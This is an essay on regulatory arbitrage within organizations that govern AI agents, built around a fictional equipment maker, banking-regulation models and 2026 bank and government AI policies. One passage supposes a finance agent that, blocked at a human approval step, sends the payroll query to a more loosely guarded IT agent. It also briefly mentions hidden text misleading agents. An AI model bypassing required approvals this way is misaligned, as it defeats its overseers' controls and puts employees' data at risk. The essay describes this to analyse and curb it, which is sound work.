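# Whether AI work moves to the most permissive part of an organization, and what prevents it

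## What it means for work to move to looser rules

Large organizations seldom govern artificial intelligence (AI) by a single set of rules. A bank may have one AI policy for its traders and another for its software engineers, and its office abroad may work under a different law. If AI work tends to move toward the unit with the loosest controls, a strict department's rules protect the organization less than they appear to, because the risky work continues in another unit. Lawyers and economists have studied the same problem in finance for decades. They call it regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or restructuring an activity, without changing its substance, so that a lighter rule applies.

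Agents have made the question pressing for AI. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over several steps, using tools and sometimes handing work to other agents. Most agents today combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with software that gives it tools, a memory and a way to communicate. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, observe that business units tend to automate their work separately and then find that their agents need one another. A human resources agent that processes a new hire needs an IT agent to open accounts and a finance agent to set up the payroll. Such connections save time, but a task can also move through them from one set of rules to another.

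Reid and colleagues analyze only organizations that control how all their agents run, under one shared framework of oversight. They leave separately governed agents to future work. A large company can fall between these two cases if it has one owner but several sets of rules.

### An invented company

Calder is a fictional company that makes hospital equipment. It has finance, human resources (HR) and IT departments, with a head office in its home country and a second office overseas. Each department sets the guardrails for its own AI agents. A guardrail is any rule or technical limit on what an AI system may do, such as a blocked action, a required approval or a log.

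In finance, a person must approve every agent request that touches payroll records, and staff read the logs each week. HR lets its agents open personnel files but blocks them from sending anything outside the company. IT has the loosest rules of the three, since its agents may query any internal database as long as the software keeps a log.

The overseas office follows the departments' rules with two differences. The home country's law requires a written assessment before an employer uses AI to rank job applicants, and the overseas country has no such law. The vendor of Calder's best AI model does not serve the overseas country, so staff there use a weaker one.

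A policy domain is a department, subsidiary or country within which one set of AI rules applies. Each of Calder's departments and countries is a policy domain, and they overlap, so an HR agent overseas falls under both HR's rules and the local ones. The domains can't be ranked from strictest to loosest, because the overseas office is looser than head office about ranking applicants but stricter about which models staff can use. The most permissive part of Calder therefore depends on the task.

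Suppose a finance analyst wants a list of overtime claims that don't match the payroll records. A finance agent can produce the list after someone approves the request. It can also pass the query to an IT agent, which runs it immediately and sends back the same list.

### Why the rules differ

Some of the differences at Calder follow from risk. Finance can pay out money by mistake, and HR holds files that would hurt people if they leaked. Real companies also draw such lines, though not always for a clear reason. In October 2026 the investment bank Goldman Sachs restricted its advanced coding tools to engineers, according to reporting by Bloomberg and others that Cornelißen (2026) relays in *Goldman Sachs*. "Strats", the quantitative developers who work between trading and technology, kept their access. Traders and bankers lost it after months of using Claude Code and GitHub's AI tools to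 watch client trading flows and to produce text and charts, and they currently have no internal replacement. Cornelißen finds the bank's official justification thin. A trader who still wants what those tools produce now has to get it from an engineer or a strat.

Access to AI models can differ between countries because of law or because of vendors' own limits, and people in an office can easily confuse the two. Mainland China prohibits American models such as ChatGPT and Claude, while in Hong Kong the American companies themselves set the limits, as Reuters' *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from Anthropic AI use, FT reports* (2026) explains. Goldman's Hong Kong bankers lost access to Claude in the spring of 2026. Reuters' *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI, source says* (2026) attributes the decision to the bank's strict reading of its contract with Anthropic,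 which makes Claude, after consulting the company. Gemini and ChatGPT stayed available on the same internal platform, according to Private Banker International's *Goldman Sachs withdraws Anthropic AI access*, so the restriction applied to one supplier and not to AI in general.

By June, JPMorgan Chase had done much the same. It removed Claude from the drop-down list of approved models for its Hong Kong staff, while colleagues elsewhere kept it (Stanciuc, 2026, *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff*, citing the Financial Times). The bank acted because of the wording of Anthropic's usage terms, not the quality of the model.

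It also matters when a department wrote its rules. Suppose Calder's IT department wrote its AI rules in 2024, when its only AI system was a chat assistant that answered questions, and has not revised them. Those rules don't cover one agent handing work to another. Finance wrote its rules in 2026 with agents in mind. IT's rules are then looser because they are old, and nobody decided that payroll queries should be easier there. Policies can also change quickly. In July 2026 Goldman's technology chief, Marco Argenti, was still praising staff outside the technology teams for building software with AI, and the restriction came three months later.

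These banking cases come from press reports about rules. The reports show that people at the same bank can work under different AI rules depending on their job or city, but they don't show that any task moved as a result.

### Rules on paper and rules in force

Two departments can have identical rules and still differ in strictness. If IT copies finance's approval rule word for word but nobody in IT ever reads the logs, an analyst who knows this will treat IT as the easier place to get a payroll query done. The analyst cares about the strictness gap, which is the difference between two policy domains in the time, money or refusals involved in getting the same task done.

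Law has the same problem on a larger scale. Partnoy (2019) points out in *The Law of Two Prices* that even when the written rules are ideal, regulators may miss violations, have limited resources to pursue those they find, and face uncertainty in any case they bring. A firm can therefore expect a sanction smaller than the damage it causes. He argues that this expectation also makes regulatory arbitrage look profitable even when its legality is doubtful.

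Unlike most legal rules, some AI guardrails are technical. When JPMorgan removes a model from a menu, an employee in Hong Kong cannot pick it by mistake or on purpose, so the bank does not have to catch anyone. A written instruction not to use the model would depend on the bank detecting violations. A company that wants harmonization, which means making rules or their enforcement the same across policy domains, therefore has to consider enforcement as well as the text of its policies. The same applies to a common minimum, a set of controls that every policy domain must meet and may add to. If one department ignores the minimum, the strictness gap remains.

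### Four ways a task ends up under looser rules

Suppose Calder discovers that IT agents now run most payroll queries. That fact alone does not reveal why.

The move may be legitimate specialization. IT agents have better database tools and make fewer errors, so the company would want them to do this work under any rules. In banking groups, specialization can be hard to separate from arbitrage. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Holding Companies* (2024) reports that the 50 largest US bank holding companies (parent companies that control banks) had a median of 39 subsidiaries in 2017, and one had 1,258. According to a study it quotes, a group may create a subsidiary because a country requires a separate local company, or because the group wants to lower its taxes, escape burdensome rules, or settle who gets paid first in a bankruptcy. One subsidiary can serve several of these purposes.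 A useful test for Calder is whether the query would still go to IT if both departments had the same guardrails and enforced them equally.

A user may have chosen the looser unit, as when the analyst knows that finance approvals take half a day and sends the query to a friend in IT. This is the familiar form of regulatory arbitrage, in which a person compares two sets of rules and acts on the difference. *The Concept of Regulatory Arbitrage*, a chapter in a volume on law and economics, describes the practice as structuring an activity to navigate between levels of regulation that carry different costs and benefits.

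The agent may also have chosen the looser rules itself. Suppose the analyst asks the finance agent for the list and then leaves it to work alone. The request stops at the approval step, and the agent, which can call on other agents, sends the query to IT. "Chosen" here describes the agent's output, not its motives. Reid and colleagues use words like "plan" in the same way, for output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it. Only a few recent experiments have examined how often real agents behave like this.

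Work can also drift to looser rules without anyone choosing it. Calder's workflow software sends each query to the agent that has finished similar queries fastest. IT agents never wait for an approval, so they finish first, and each month they get a larger share of the payroll work. The work has ended up where the guardrails are weakest, although the engineers who wrote the routing rule cared about speed and neither they, the analyst, nor any agent compared guardrails.

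The practical reason to distinguish these cases is that they need different remedies. A reprimand may deter the analyst but will do nothing about drift. A technical block on hand-offs from finance to IT would stop the agent, but also the specialized work that Calder wants. Partnoy proposes judging regulatory arbitrage partly by the intentions and expectations of the people who engage in it, particularly whether they reasonably believe that their transaction deserves the lighter treatment. That test works for the analyst, but drift involves no such belief, so Calder would have to watch where the tasks go.

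### When a task moves

Partnoy gives the general rule: rational market participants keep engaging in regulatory arbitrage until its expected costs outweigh its expected benefits. For a single task and two units, A (strict) and B (loose), the rule becomes a simple condition. The task moves from A to B when

control cost in A − control cost in B > cost of moving + expected penalty.

The left side is the strictness gap, measured in money. The cost of moving is the cost of getting the task to B and the result back. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by what detection would cost the person responsible. If a guardrail in A blocks the task outright, the user loses the full value of the finished task, so that value is the control cost in A.

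The table applies the condition to the payroll query, using invented figures. A finance approval costs $30 in staff time and delay, and IT's log costs $6. Asking a colleague in IT takes $35 of two people's time, because the analyst has to find someone, explain the query and check what comes back. The chance of detection is 2 percent and a reprimand would cost the analyst the equivalent of $200, so the expected penalty is $4.

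| | The analyst asks a colleague | An agent hands the query over |
|---|---|---|
| Control cost in finance | $30 | $30 |
| Control cost in IT | $6 | $6 |
| Strictness gap | $24 | $24 |
| Cost of moving | $35 | $1 |
| Expected penalty | $4 | $4 |
| Result | Stays in finance (24 is less than 39) | Moves to IT (24 is more than 5) |

Calder's guardrails are the same in both columns. The only difference is that an agent now writes the request, sends it and reads the answer for about a dollar. As a result, a task moves when the strictness gap exceeds $5, rather than $39. Suppose HR's controls cost $12 on a similar query, $6 more than IT's. That gap is now large enough to send the query to IT, though it was far too small when moving the query meant finding a colleague.

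The $1 depends on how often Calder uses the connection between the two departments' agents, because the connection has a set-up cost. If Calder spends $2,000 on it and uses it for 2,000 queries, the set-up cost is $1 per query, and computing adds a few cents. If Calder uses it for 20 queries, the set-up cost is $100 per query and the analyst's query stays where it is. Rare tasks therefore move less readily than routine ones. But if Calder has already paid for the connection to process new hires, as in the example from Reid and colleagues, even the first payroll query costs almost nothing to move.

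Because moving costs only $1, the expected penalty has to provide most of the deterrence. To keep the query in finance, Calder would have to raise the chance of detection from 2 percent to at least 11.5 percent, at which point the expected penalty ($23) and the cost of moving ($1) together equal the gap. This assumes that whoever moves the query weighs the penalty. An analyst fears a reprimand, but a penalty affects an agent's behavior only if its developers or users build the consequence into its training or instructions.

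Moving also has drawbacks that are hard to measure in dollars. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019), law professor Elizabeth Pollman asks why companies do not engage in more regulatory arbitrage. She starts with legal scholar Victor Fleischer's list of legal, professional, ethical and political constraints and transaction costs, then adds public disapproval and what she calls bundling. A company usually cannot pick just one law, because each law comes with other laws and with resources such as skilled workers. Technology companies start in California, for example, despite its high taxes and costs. A company can move more easily when it can pick out a single rule. Facebook had managed the data of 1.5 billion users from Ireland, where it benefited from low corporate taxes, and then changed its terms of service so that its US headquarters,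 under less strict privacy law, would handle the data.

Calder has bundles too, because IT's loose guardrails come with IT's tools and knowledge. A query that needs an accountant's judgment will get a wrong answer there. Agents weaken this constraint when they can split a task, because they can send IT only the step that finance's guardrail would have held up and keep the rest.

Partnoy argues that the gap does not close by itself as more work moves, unlike a price difference between two shops, which shrinks when customers notice it. In his example, a financial institution bears $1 in extra costs on a $100 share because of a rule about capital, but only 50 cents on an equivalent contract. The 50-cent difference will remain until someone changes the rule, however many contracts traders buy. At Calder, likewise, finance's approval step takes just as long however many queries have gone to IT.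 A long queue in IT would narrow the gap, but Calder can run extra copies of an agent far more cheaply than it can hire staff, so queues will restrain agents less than they restrain people.

### Leakage

A strict rule can still reduce an activity overall even if some of it moves to looser rules. How much it does so depends on leakage, the share of the activity cut under the stricter rule that reappears under a looser one. The term comes from financial regulation. *Regulatory arbitrage in action*, a 2015 Bank of England working paper, uses it for activity that migrates to institutions the rule doesn't cover.

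Suppose finance introduces its approval rule and its agents then run 300 fewer payroll queries a month. If 100 of those queries move to IT, leakage is 100 divided by 300, or one third, which is close to what economists have measured in UK banking. Agents no longer run the other 200, because staff do without them or do the work by hand.

Whether Calder is safer depends on how much riskier the 100 queries are in IT. Let each query carry one unit of expected harm under finance's old rules and *r* units in IT. The rule removes 300 units in finance and adds 100 × *r* in IT:

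change in harm = −300 + 100*r*.

If a query is equally risky in both places, harm falls by 200 units. If it is twice as risky in IT, harm falls by 100. At three times the risk, harm doesn't change, and at five times, harm to Calder rises by 200. The break-even risk ratio is one divided by the leakage share, so a rule that leaks a tenth of what it cuts reduces total harm unless the loose unit is more than ten times as risky.

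The relevant risk is that of the queries that moved, which can differ greatly from the average risk of IT's work. IT may have light guardrails because most of what it does is harmless. When a payroll query moves there, staff who have never had to protect salary records now handle sensitive data. The chain may still be unsafe even if every department's guardrails suit its own agents, which fits Reid and colleagues' general point that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents."

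The formula leaves out two things that could matter. The queries that stay in finance may become safer under the new rule, and the work that people now do by hand has its own risks.

Measuring leakage also takes more than dividing one count by another. IT might have run more payroll queries that month anyway. If 40 of the 100 would have appeared without finance's new rule, only 60 leaked, and the share is a fifth. To estimate how many would have appeared anyway, Calder would need a comparison, such as a similar kind of query that the rule did not affect. It would also need to recognize finance queries that appear in IT's logs under another name.

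### Why banking is the comparison

Most of the measured evidence on this subject comes from banking. A capital requirement is the minimum share of a bank's funding that must come from its owners, so that losses do not fall on depositors. Owners' money is expensive, so a higher requirement gives a bank a reason to lend less or to lend from somewhere else. A bank can operate abroad through a branch, which is part of the bank itself and supervised mainly by its home country, or through a subsidiary, which is a separate company supervised by the country where it operates. When a country raises its capital requirement, local banks and subsidiaries must comply, but foreign branches may not have to and can take over some of the lending.

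Supervisors have two standard responses. Under reciprocity, an authority applies a stricter foreign rule to its own firms when they operate in the territory where that rule applies. Under consolidated supervision, one supervisor oversees a whole group of companies, and the group's parts are still supervised individually. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Federal Reserve does this for bank holding companies in the United States, but defers to the specialist regulators of their banking, securities and insurance businesses.

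A banking group closely resembles Calder in several ways. It has one owner and many units under unequal rules, and its managers can often decide which unit does a piece of business. Bank holding companies grew early on because banks wanted to get around US laws that restricted them from opening branches in the first half of the twentieth century. A holding company could own several banks, even in different states. Banks also report their lending to supervisors, which gives economists decades of figures from before and after each change in the rules.

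The comparison may fail because AI tasks are less measurable and less fungible than capital. A loan has a size in money, and a million borrowed from a branch serves the customer about as well as a million from a subsidiary. A task has no natural unit. One agent's log may record a single query where another's records twelve steps, and an IT agent may not be able to replace a finance agent at all. These differences make leakage harder to measure in AI work and may also make it smaller. But agents can move easily, which tends to make leakage larger, so a leakage share from banking cannot simply be applied to a company like Calder. Authority also differs, because two countries' bank supervisors have to negotiate to close a gap between their rules, while Calder's chief executive could close the gap between finance and IT by ordering both to follow the same rule and checking that they do.

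## The case for one common standard

Supporters of a common standard would give Calder's chief executive two reasons to put every department under the same AI rules. First, when work can move freely between departments, the company is only as well protected as the department with the loosest rules. Second, a department that writes its own rules has a motive to make them looser than the company needs. Both reasons rest mostly on economic theory about bank regulators, and those who apply them to AI offer proposals and warnings but no measurements.

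### The loosest unit sets the level

Calder's payroll query costs $30 in finance but only $11 when an agent sends it to IT: $6 for IT's controls and $5 for the move and the expected penalty. If finance adds a second approver and its control cost doubles to $60, the query still costs $11, because the agent was already sending it to IT. Each dollar that IT adds to its own controls, however, raises the cost of the query by a dollar. If finance's cost stays at $30, this continues until IT's controls reach $25, when sending the query there no longer saves money.

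A task that can move faces only the controls on its cheapest route:

effective control cost = the smallest value, across all units, of (control cost in the unit + cost of reaching it).

The easier it is to send work to other units, the closer the effective burden of controls gets to that of the loosest unit. On this view, Calder should stop refining finance's rules and fix IT's. But the argument applies only to tasks that can move. A query that needs an accountant's judgment stays in finance, where finance's rules still protect it.

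Divided oversight can weaken protection even when no work moves, because nobody is clearly responsible. Amit Seru, a finance professor at Stanford, makes this case against US bank supervision in *Fixing the Fracture* (2025), a brief from the university's economic policy institute, SIEPR. State and federal regulators take turns supervising nearly 70 percent of US commercial banks, and a study Seru co-wrote found that the state supervisors were more lenient toward the same banks. When Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic failed in 2023, he writes, regulators shifted blame and acted too late. Seru wants fewer overlapping supervisors rather than stricter rules in general, and he objects to current compliance costs. He concedes that abolishing the dual system may be impractical.

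### Competition in laxity

The other reason is that a country that keeps its banks safe bears the cost of strict rules itself, while foreigners who lend to those banks share the protection. Sinn (2003) concluded that countries acting alone therefore regulate too little. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2006) independently reached a related result in *Competition among regulators and credit market integration*, which may contain the first formal model of a race to the bottom among regulators.

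In the two-country version of their model, banks compete across the border, but each bank answers only to its home regulator. Each regulator wants its banks to be stable and profitable. Dell'Ariccia (2016), in *Governance and Policy Challenges*, suggests that a regulator may care about profit because the banks have captured it or because it cares about everyone with a stake in them. Stricter rules make banks safer but less profitable, so each regulator tightens them until the next loss of profit would outweigh the added stability.

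That choice also affects the other country. Safer banks at home make foreign banks safer, for instance because they are more likely to pay their debts, but the home regulator ignores this benefit. Stricter rules also make home banks less competitive abroad, and the home regulator gives that loss full weight. Both effects lead it to set laxer rules. In the resulting Nash equilibrium, where each regulator does the best it can given what the other does, both standards are lower than the two regulators would choose if they took each other's interests into account.

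Department heads are in a similar position if their company judges them on output. The formula below is a simplified illustration with invented figures, not Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's own. Let *s* be the hours of human review that a department requires per 100 agent tasks, and *s′* the hours that the other department requires. Each head's yearly result, in thousands of dollars, is

result = *v* × *s* + 2*s′* − ½*s*² − 3(*s* − *s′*).

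The first term is the harm a department avoids through its own review. Mistakes do more harm in finance, so *v* is 7 there and 5 in IT. The second is the protection a department gets from the other department's review, because the two share data. The third is the burden of review, which rises faster as the hours increase. The last is the work a department loses when its rules are stricter than the other's.

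Finance's head gains 7 from one more hour of review, but the hour costs her about *s* and loses her 3 in departing work. She therefore stops at 4 hours, and the same reasoning leads IT's head to stop at 2. Calder as a whole would also count the 2 that the hour adds in protection for the other department, and would ignore the 3 in departing work because the other department gains it. It would therefore want 9 hours in finance and 7 in IT. Each department is 5 hours short, 2 because its head ignores the benefit to the other department and 3 because its head fears losing work.

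| | Hours in finance | Hours in IT | Finance's result | IT's result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each head decides alone | 4 | 2 | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Common standard at finance's old level | 4 | 4 | 28 | 20 | 48 |
| Common standard slightly higher | 5 | 5 | 32.5 | 22.5 | 55 |
| Best common standard | 8 | 8 | 40 | 24 | 64 |
| Best separate standards | 9 | 7 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 65 |

### When a shared regulator is better

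A shared regulator would weigh the effects of its rules on both countries. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez assume that it must apply the same standards everywhere, so its rules fit local needs less well. They find that countries are more likely to accept a shared regulator when they resemble each other. *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia, 2001), the earlier version of the model, also shows that the benefits of sharing a regulator grow as the countries' financial systems become more integrated.

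Both results hold at Calder. The best common standard, 8 hours, is one hour off each department's ideal, while competition leaves each department five hours below it. If finance needed 18 hours and IT needed 6, a common standard of 12 would be six hours off for both, and Calder would do better to let each head decide alone. If work moved more easily, competition would leave both departments further below their ideals, and a common standard would be worth adopting even for less similar departments.

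Dell'Ariccia and Marquez also find that all countries will prefer shared regulation only if its standard is higher than the strictest country's had been. In the table, if Calder extends finance's 4 hours to IT, IT's result falls from 22 to 20, because IT has to do more review and finance does nothing in return. At 5 hours, finance tightens too, and both heads get better results than under the old rules. IT would therefore not agree to a compromise halfway between the old rules.

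Agreements among only some of the parties are harder to reach. If finance and HR adopt a common rule and IT stays out, they lose work to IT, which makes the agreement less attractive to them. IT also has less reason to join, because it already benefits from their stricter rules. Dell’Ariccia infers that an agreement among some parties will not necessarily grow to include all of them.

Calder's chief executive does not need anyone's consent, so she could also order 9 hours in finance and 7 in IT, which gives a slightly better total than 8 in both. The model by itself therefore supports a single rule-setter more than a single rule. To argue for a single rule, supporters have to return to the problem of the loosest unit, because a two-hour difference gives agents a reason to send finance's work to IT. The formula counts no harm to Calder from such moves, but in practice there may be some.

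### Where the model may not apply

In *Regulatory stringency as a competitive tool for financial centres*, Cañón Salazar, Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2024) object to the 2006 model's assumption that a bank can operate freely in either country under its home rules. In their model, a bank must choose where to locate, and that place's rules apply. The older assumption may suit AI agents better than it suits banks, because an IT agent that runs finance's query works on finance's data under IT's guardrails.

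Their regulators want both stability and growth, much like department heads who answer for accidents as well as output. If one regulator cares far more about growth than its rival does, the rival keeps the rules it would choose if no bank could move, and all the mobile banks go to the first regulator. At Calder, finance would keep its approval step and IT would receive every query that could be moved out of finance.

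Loosening spreads from one regulator to the other when both care about growth to a similar degree. Giving the more cautious regulator a stronger growth target makes both loosen their standards, but giving the growth-minded one a stronger target does not. On this model, Calder would do more damage by giving finance's head a demanding output target than by raising IT's target. Standards never fall as far as banks would like, because regulators bear some of the cost of bank failures. But the lowest available standard drops when more banks are willing to move, and easy hand-offs between agents could have the same effect inside a company.

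Competition can also make rules too strict. *Regulatory Competition in Capital Standards with Selection Effects among Banks* starts from the fact that several countries have set capital requirements above the international minimum. In its model, a country's requirement changes which banks operate there, shifts risk onto foreign taxpayers and reduces lending in the shared market. If governments care equally about bank profits, taxpayers and consumers, countries acting alone set higher requirements than they would together, so a common standard would still improve matters, but by loosening the rules.

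Something similar could happen at Calder if the company judged IT on its budget instead of its output. Payroll queries from finance would then be a burden, and the head of IT might tighten the rules to keep them out. Before applying the model, Calder would need to know whether its department heads want more work or less.

### Common standards for AI

Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University applied the argument to countries' AI laws in the university's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (March 2026). He compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. If one country requires strict tests of advanced models and another is lax, developers may move their work, and avoiding safety rules can become a competitive advantage. In Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), the law student Aryan Sharma warns that companies can exploit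 permissive countries and reach strict ones through intermediaries. Neither names a developer that has moved its work to avoid strict rules.

Marwala thinks a single global regulator is unlikely. He wants governments to agree on core safety standards and then recognize each other's certificates, and he would require developers to keep auditable records of how they train and test their models. If countries recognized each other's certificates before agreeing on the standards, developers could apply wherever approval was easiest, and the country with the loosest rules would again set the standard for the rest.

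On November 30, 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four principles: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and be kept out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham's stated concern is that humans could lose control of AI, not that companies will seek out lax rules.

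The Compact is still only a proposal. Britain hopes to secure it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, and its AI Security Institute has promised to publish standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is also putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable among the obstacles. If either the United States or China stayed out, the remaining countries would have the partial union that Dell'Ariccia and Marquez consider hard to form and extend.

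Six US companies have promised more. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), though Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) mentions that federal legislation could follow. On December 3 the companies committed to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to a White House statement that Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are meant partly to keep models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways.

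The published wording does not commit the six companies to the same standards, so each may write its own. They have all agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. It is too early to say whether the companies will adopt a common standard.

### What supporters have to show

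To justify one standard for a company like Calder, supporters have to show that work moves, that the movement does harm, and that a common standard would stop it.

The clearest evidence of movement would be logs showing that payroll queries leave finance after it tightens its rules. But competition to offer looser rules can do damage even when no work moves. If finance and IT had identical needs, with *v* at 6 in both, each head would settle on 3 hours and no work would move, although Calder would want 8. An investigator would therefore also have to look for heads who loosened their rules, or gave up plans to tighten them, for fear of losing work.

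Supporters of a common standard need separate evidence that moving queries from finance to IT causes harm, because IT may handle them as safely as finance did. They also need to show that the harm from moved work outweighs the disadvantages of making departments with different needs follow the same rule, but they don't have to show that leakage made finance's rule backfire.

A common standard also may not stop the movement, because somebody in each department has to enforce it. As the euro area was moving bank supervision to the European Central Bank, Dell'Ariccia warned that a local supervisor who is more lenient than the central one might prefer not to discover a bank's risks, since the central supervisor would act on what it learned. An IT head who considers Calder's standard excessive could likewise leave the logs unread. And the standard would not bind a contractor's agents or an analyst's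 personal account with an AI company, where Calder keeps no logs.

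## The case for letting rules differ

Calder also has a legal department and a marketing department, whose agents can do different kinds of damage. Legal's agents read draft contracts and letters about lawsuits, which could hurt the company if the other side saw them. Marketing's agents write for the public, so they have little to leak, but a false claim about a ventilator could mislead a hospital. If a lawyer had to approve everything that leaves the company, marketing would wait days to publish a trade-fair notice. But if the company checked only product claims, as marketing does, nobody would look for confidential terms in contracts before they went out.

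Opponents of a common standard start from mismatches like this one. They draw their arguments from public finance, economic theory and banking, so they reason about AI by analogy, as supporters do.

### Rules that fit the work

The economist Wallace Oates gave the argument its standard form in his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*. Under his "decentralization theorem", if a service benefits only the people of one district and local governments can provide it as cheaply as the central government, letting each district choose its own level is at least as good as giving every district the same level. In *The New Federalism*, Oates (1982) gives refuse collection and fire protection as examples of such services, and leaves national defense to the central government because its benefits reach every district.

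Suppose Calder's ideal amount of human review is 16 hours per 100 agent tasks in legal and 6 in marketing. Under the invented formula used earlier for finance and IT, a rule that is *x* hours off a department's ideal costs Calder ½*x*² thousand dollars a year. The best single rule, 11 hours, is five hours off for both departments and costs $25,000 a year in total. If the two ideals are *d* hours apart, the best single rule costs *d*²/4 thousand dollars a year, so doubling the difference quadruples the cost.

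As with finance and IT, however, heads who decide alone require too little review. If each stops *k* hours short of the ideal, the total cost is *k*². Separate rules are better when

*k* < *d*/2.

For legal and marketing, that means a shortfall of less than five hours. At two hours, separate rules cost $4,000.

Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, describe two models in which local choice is better under some conditions. In Besley and Coate's model, local choice is better when spillovers (effects on neighboring districts) are weak, and central choice when they are strong. In Brueckner's, local choice is better when groups want sufficiently different things, or when little capital leaves a district that raises its taxes. Agents make it easy to move work out of a strict department, so Calder can rely less on that last condition than a city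 can.

But strong spillovers don't always favor central control. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) points out that if districts spend more on a service when they choose for themselves, their neighbors also benefit from the extra spending.

A small group of regulators, mostly from rich countries, writes the international banking standards, which can fit poorer countries badly. Beck, Jones and Knaack (2019) argue in *Mind the gap* that poorer countries incur substantial costs and risks when they adopt those standards unchanged, and that many do so partly out of concern for reputation and competition.

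Oates compares local choice with a single level for everyone, but Calder's chief executive could order 16 hours in legal and 6 in marketing. Defenders of local rules therefore need a reason to think she would get those numbers wrong.

### What head office cannot know

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gives one reason to let rules differ. Arguing against central economic planning, he wrote that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place." A shipper, for example, earns a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Such knowledge can't reach a central authority as statistics, because statistics lump together things whose differences matter. Hayek therefore concluded that decisions that depend on it should be left to the "man on the spot."

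A lawyer at Calder may know that a supplier is about to sue, which makes an ordinary delivery schedule sensitive this week. Head office sees only that the legal department's agents ran 4,000 document queries without an incident. Hayek also thought that economic problems arise only when something changes. AI tools change every few months, and a department that sets its own rule can adjust it the day it notices a problem.

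Hayek made an exception for scientific knowledge, which well-chosen experts may hold best. Knowing how AI models fail, such as when text hidden in a document misleads an agent, is closer to scientific knowledge, and a marketing manager is unlikely to have it. Head office can also learn more from detailed logs than from the statistics Hayek had in mind, though the logs omit whatever the lawyer never wrote down. And a department head who knows about a risk may still ignore it if the company judges her on output.

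Local decision-makers also need to know how their choices affect everyone else. Hayek argued that prices provide this information. A buyer can learn from the price of tin that it has become scarce without knowing why. Calder has no price for the risk that one department's agents create for another, but a matching grant, Oates's remedy for spillovers, could serve as one. Agrawal and colleagues explain that under such a grant, the central government pays part of the cost of a local service, and a larger share when the spillovers are larger.

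In the finance and IT example, suppose head office credits each department with $5,000 a year for every hour in its review standard. Finance then chooses 9 hours and IT chooses 7, the best levels for Calder. Head office needs to estimate only the effects between departments, not how much harm review prevents inside each one. But the standards still differ by two hours, so agents still have an incentive to send finance's work to IT.

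### Choosing between rule-makers

Economists in the 1950s doubted that any market could reveal how much people value public services, since everyone has a reason to understate their wishes and let others pay. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that people reveal their wishes by moving. One family leaving the city may choose a suburb for its schools, and another may choose a different one for its golf course. These choices also discipline officials. Tiebout wrote that a city manager "will find himself out of a job" if his taxes are high compared with those of similar towns.

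At Calder, marketing's writers might start sending drafts to IT's agents because marketing's own approval takes two days. The head of marketing would then learn that her writers find the rule too slow. She might not find out otherwise, because an overly strict rule causes delays rather than incidents. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez treat the loss of business as pressure toward lax rules, but on Tiebout's view it is useful information.

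Which view is right depends on who bears the harm. Tiebout assumed that people can move freely, know what each community offers and have many communities to choose from. He also assumed that no community's services affect another. The payroll query violates the last assumption. The analyst who sends it to IT saves half a day, but a leak would harm the employees whose salaries are in the records. The analyst's choice doesn't reflect their interests, so the popularity of IT's rules is not evidence that the rules are good.

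Tiebout recognized that a town suffers if its neighbor enforces the law badly, and he accepted that large effects of this kind may call for some form of integration, citing the state police and the FBI. In *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, Bewley (1981) showed that a rigorous version of the theory needs assumptions that make local public goods "essentially private," and he concluded that Tiebout's approach doesn't lead to a satisfactory general theory.

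Studies of where households live give mixed support for Tiebout's theory. In two studies that Agrawal and colleagues review, Banzhaf and Walsh found that people moved into areas where toxic pollution had fallen, as Tiebout would expect. But Rhode and Strumpf found that communities had grown more alike over time, when sorting should have made them more different.

Defenders can reply that Calder should fix the problems with letting staff choose between departments' agents, not end the choice. It could charge finance for any incident caused by a query that finance sent to IT, or allow the choice only for work that can't hurt anyone else. The departments could also bargain. For example, finance might pay IT to review payroll queries more carefully. In a model by Wellisch, communities that make voluntary payments to one another reach efficient levels of service despite spillovers. Agrawal and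 colleagues regard such results as possible exceptions to the general view that spillovers cause inefficiency. But a bargain that suits both finance and IT could still neglect the employees.

### One mistake made everywhere

A common rule can also be wrong, and then everyone who follows it makes the same mistake. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, blames this problem for part of the 2008 financial crisis. The Basel Accords, the international standards for bank capital, required more capital for assets that regulators considered riskier. In her simplified figures, a bank needed $80 of capital to lend $1,000 to a business, $40 to lend it to a homebuyer, and only $16 to hold $1,000 of highly rated securities backed by home loans. The $40 required for a $1,000 mortgage could therefore support $2,500 of these securities.

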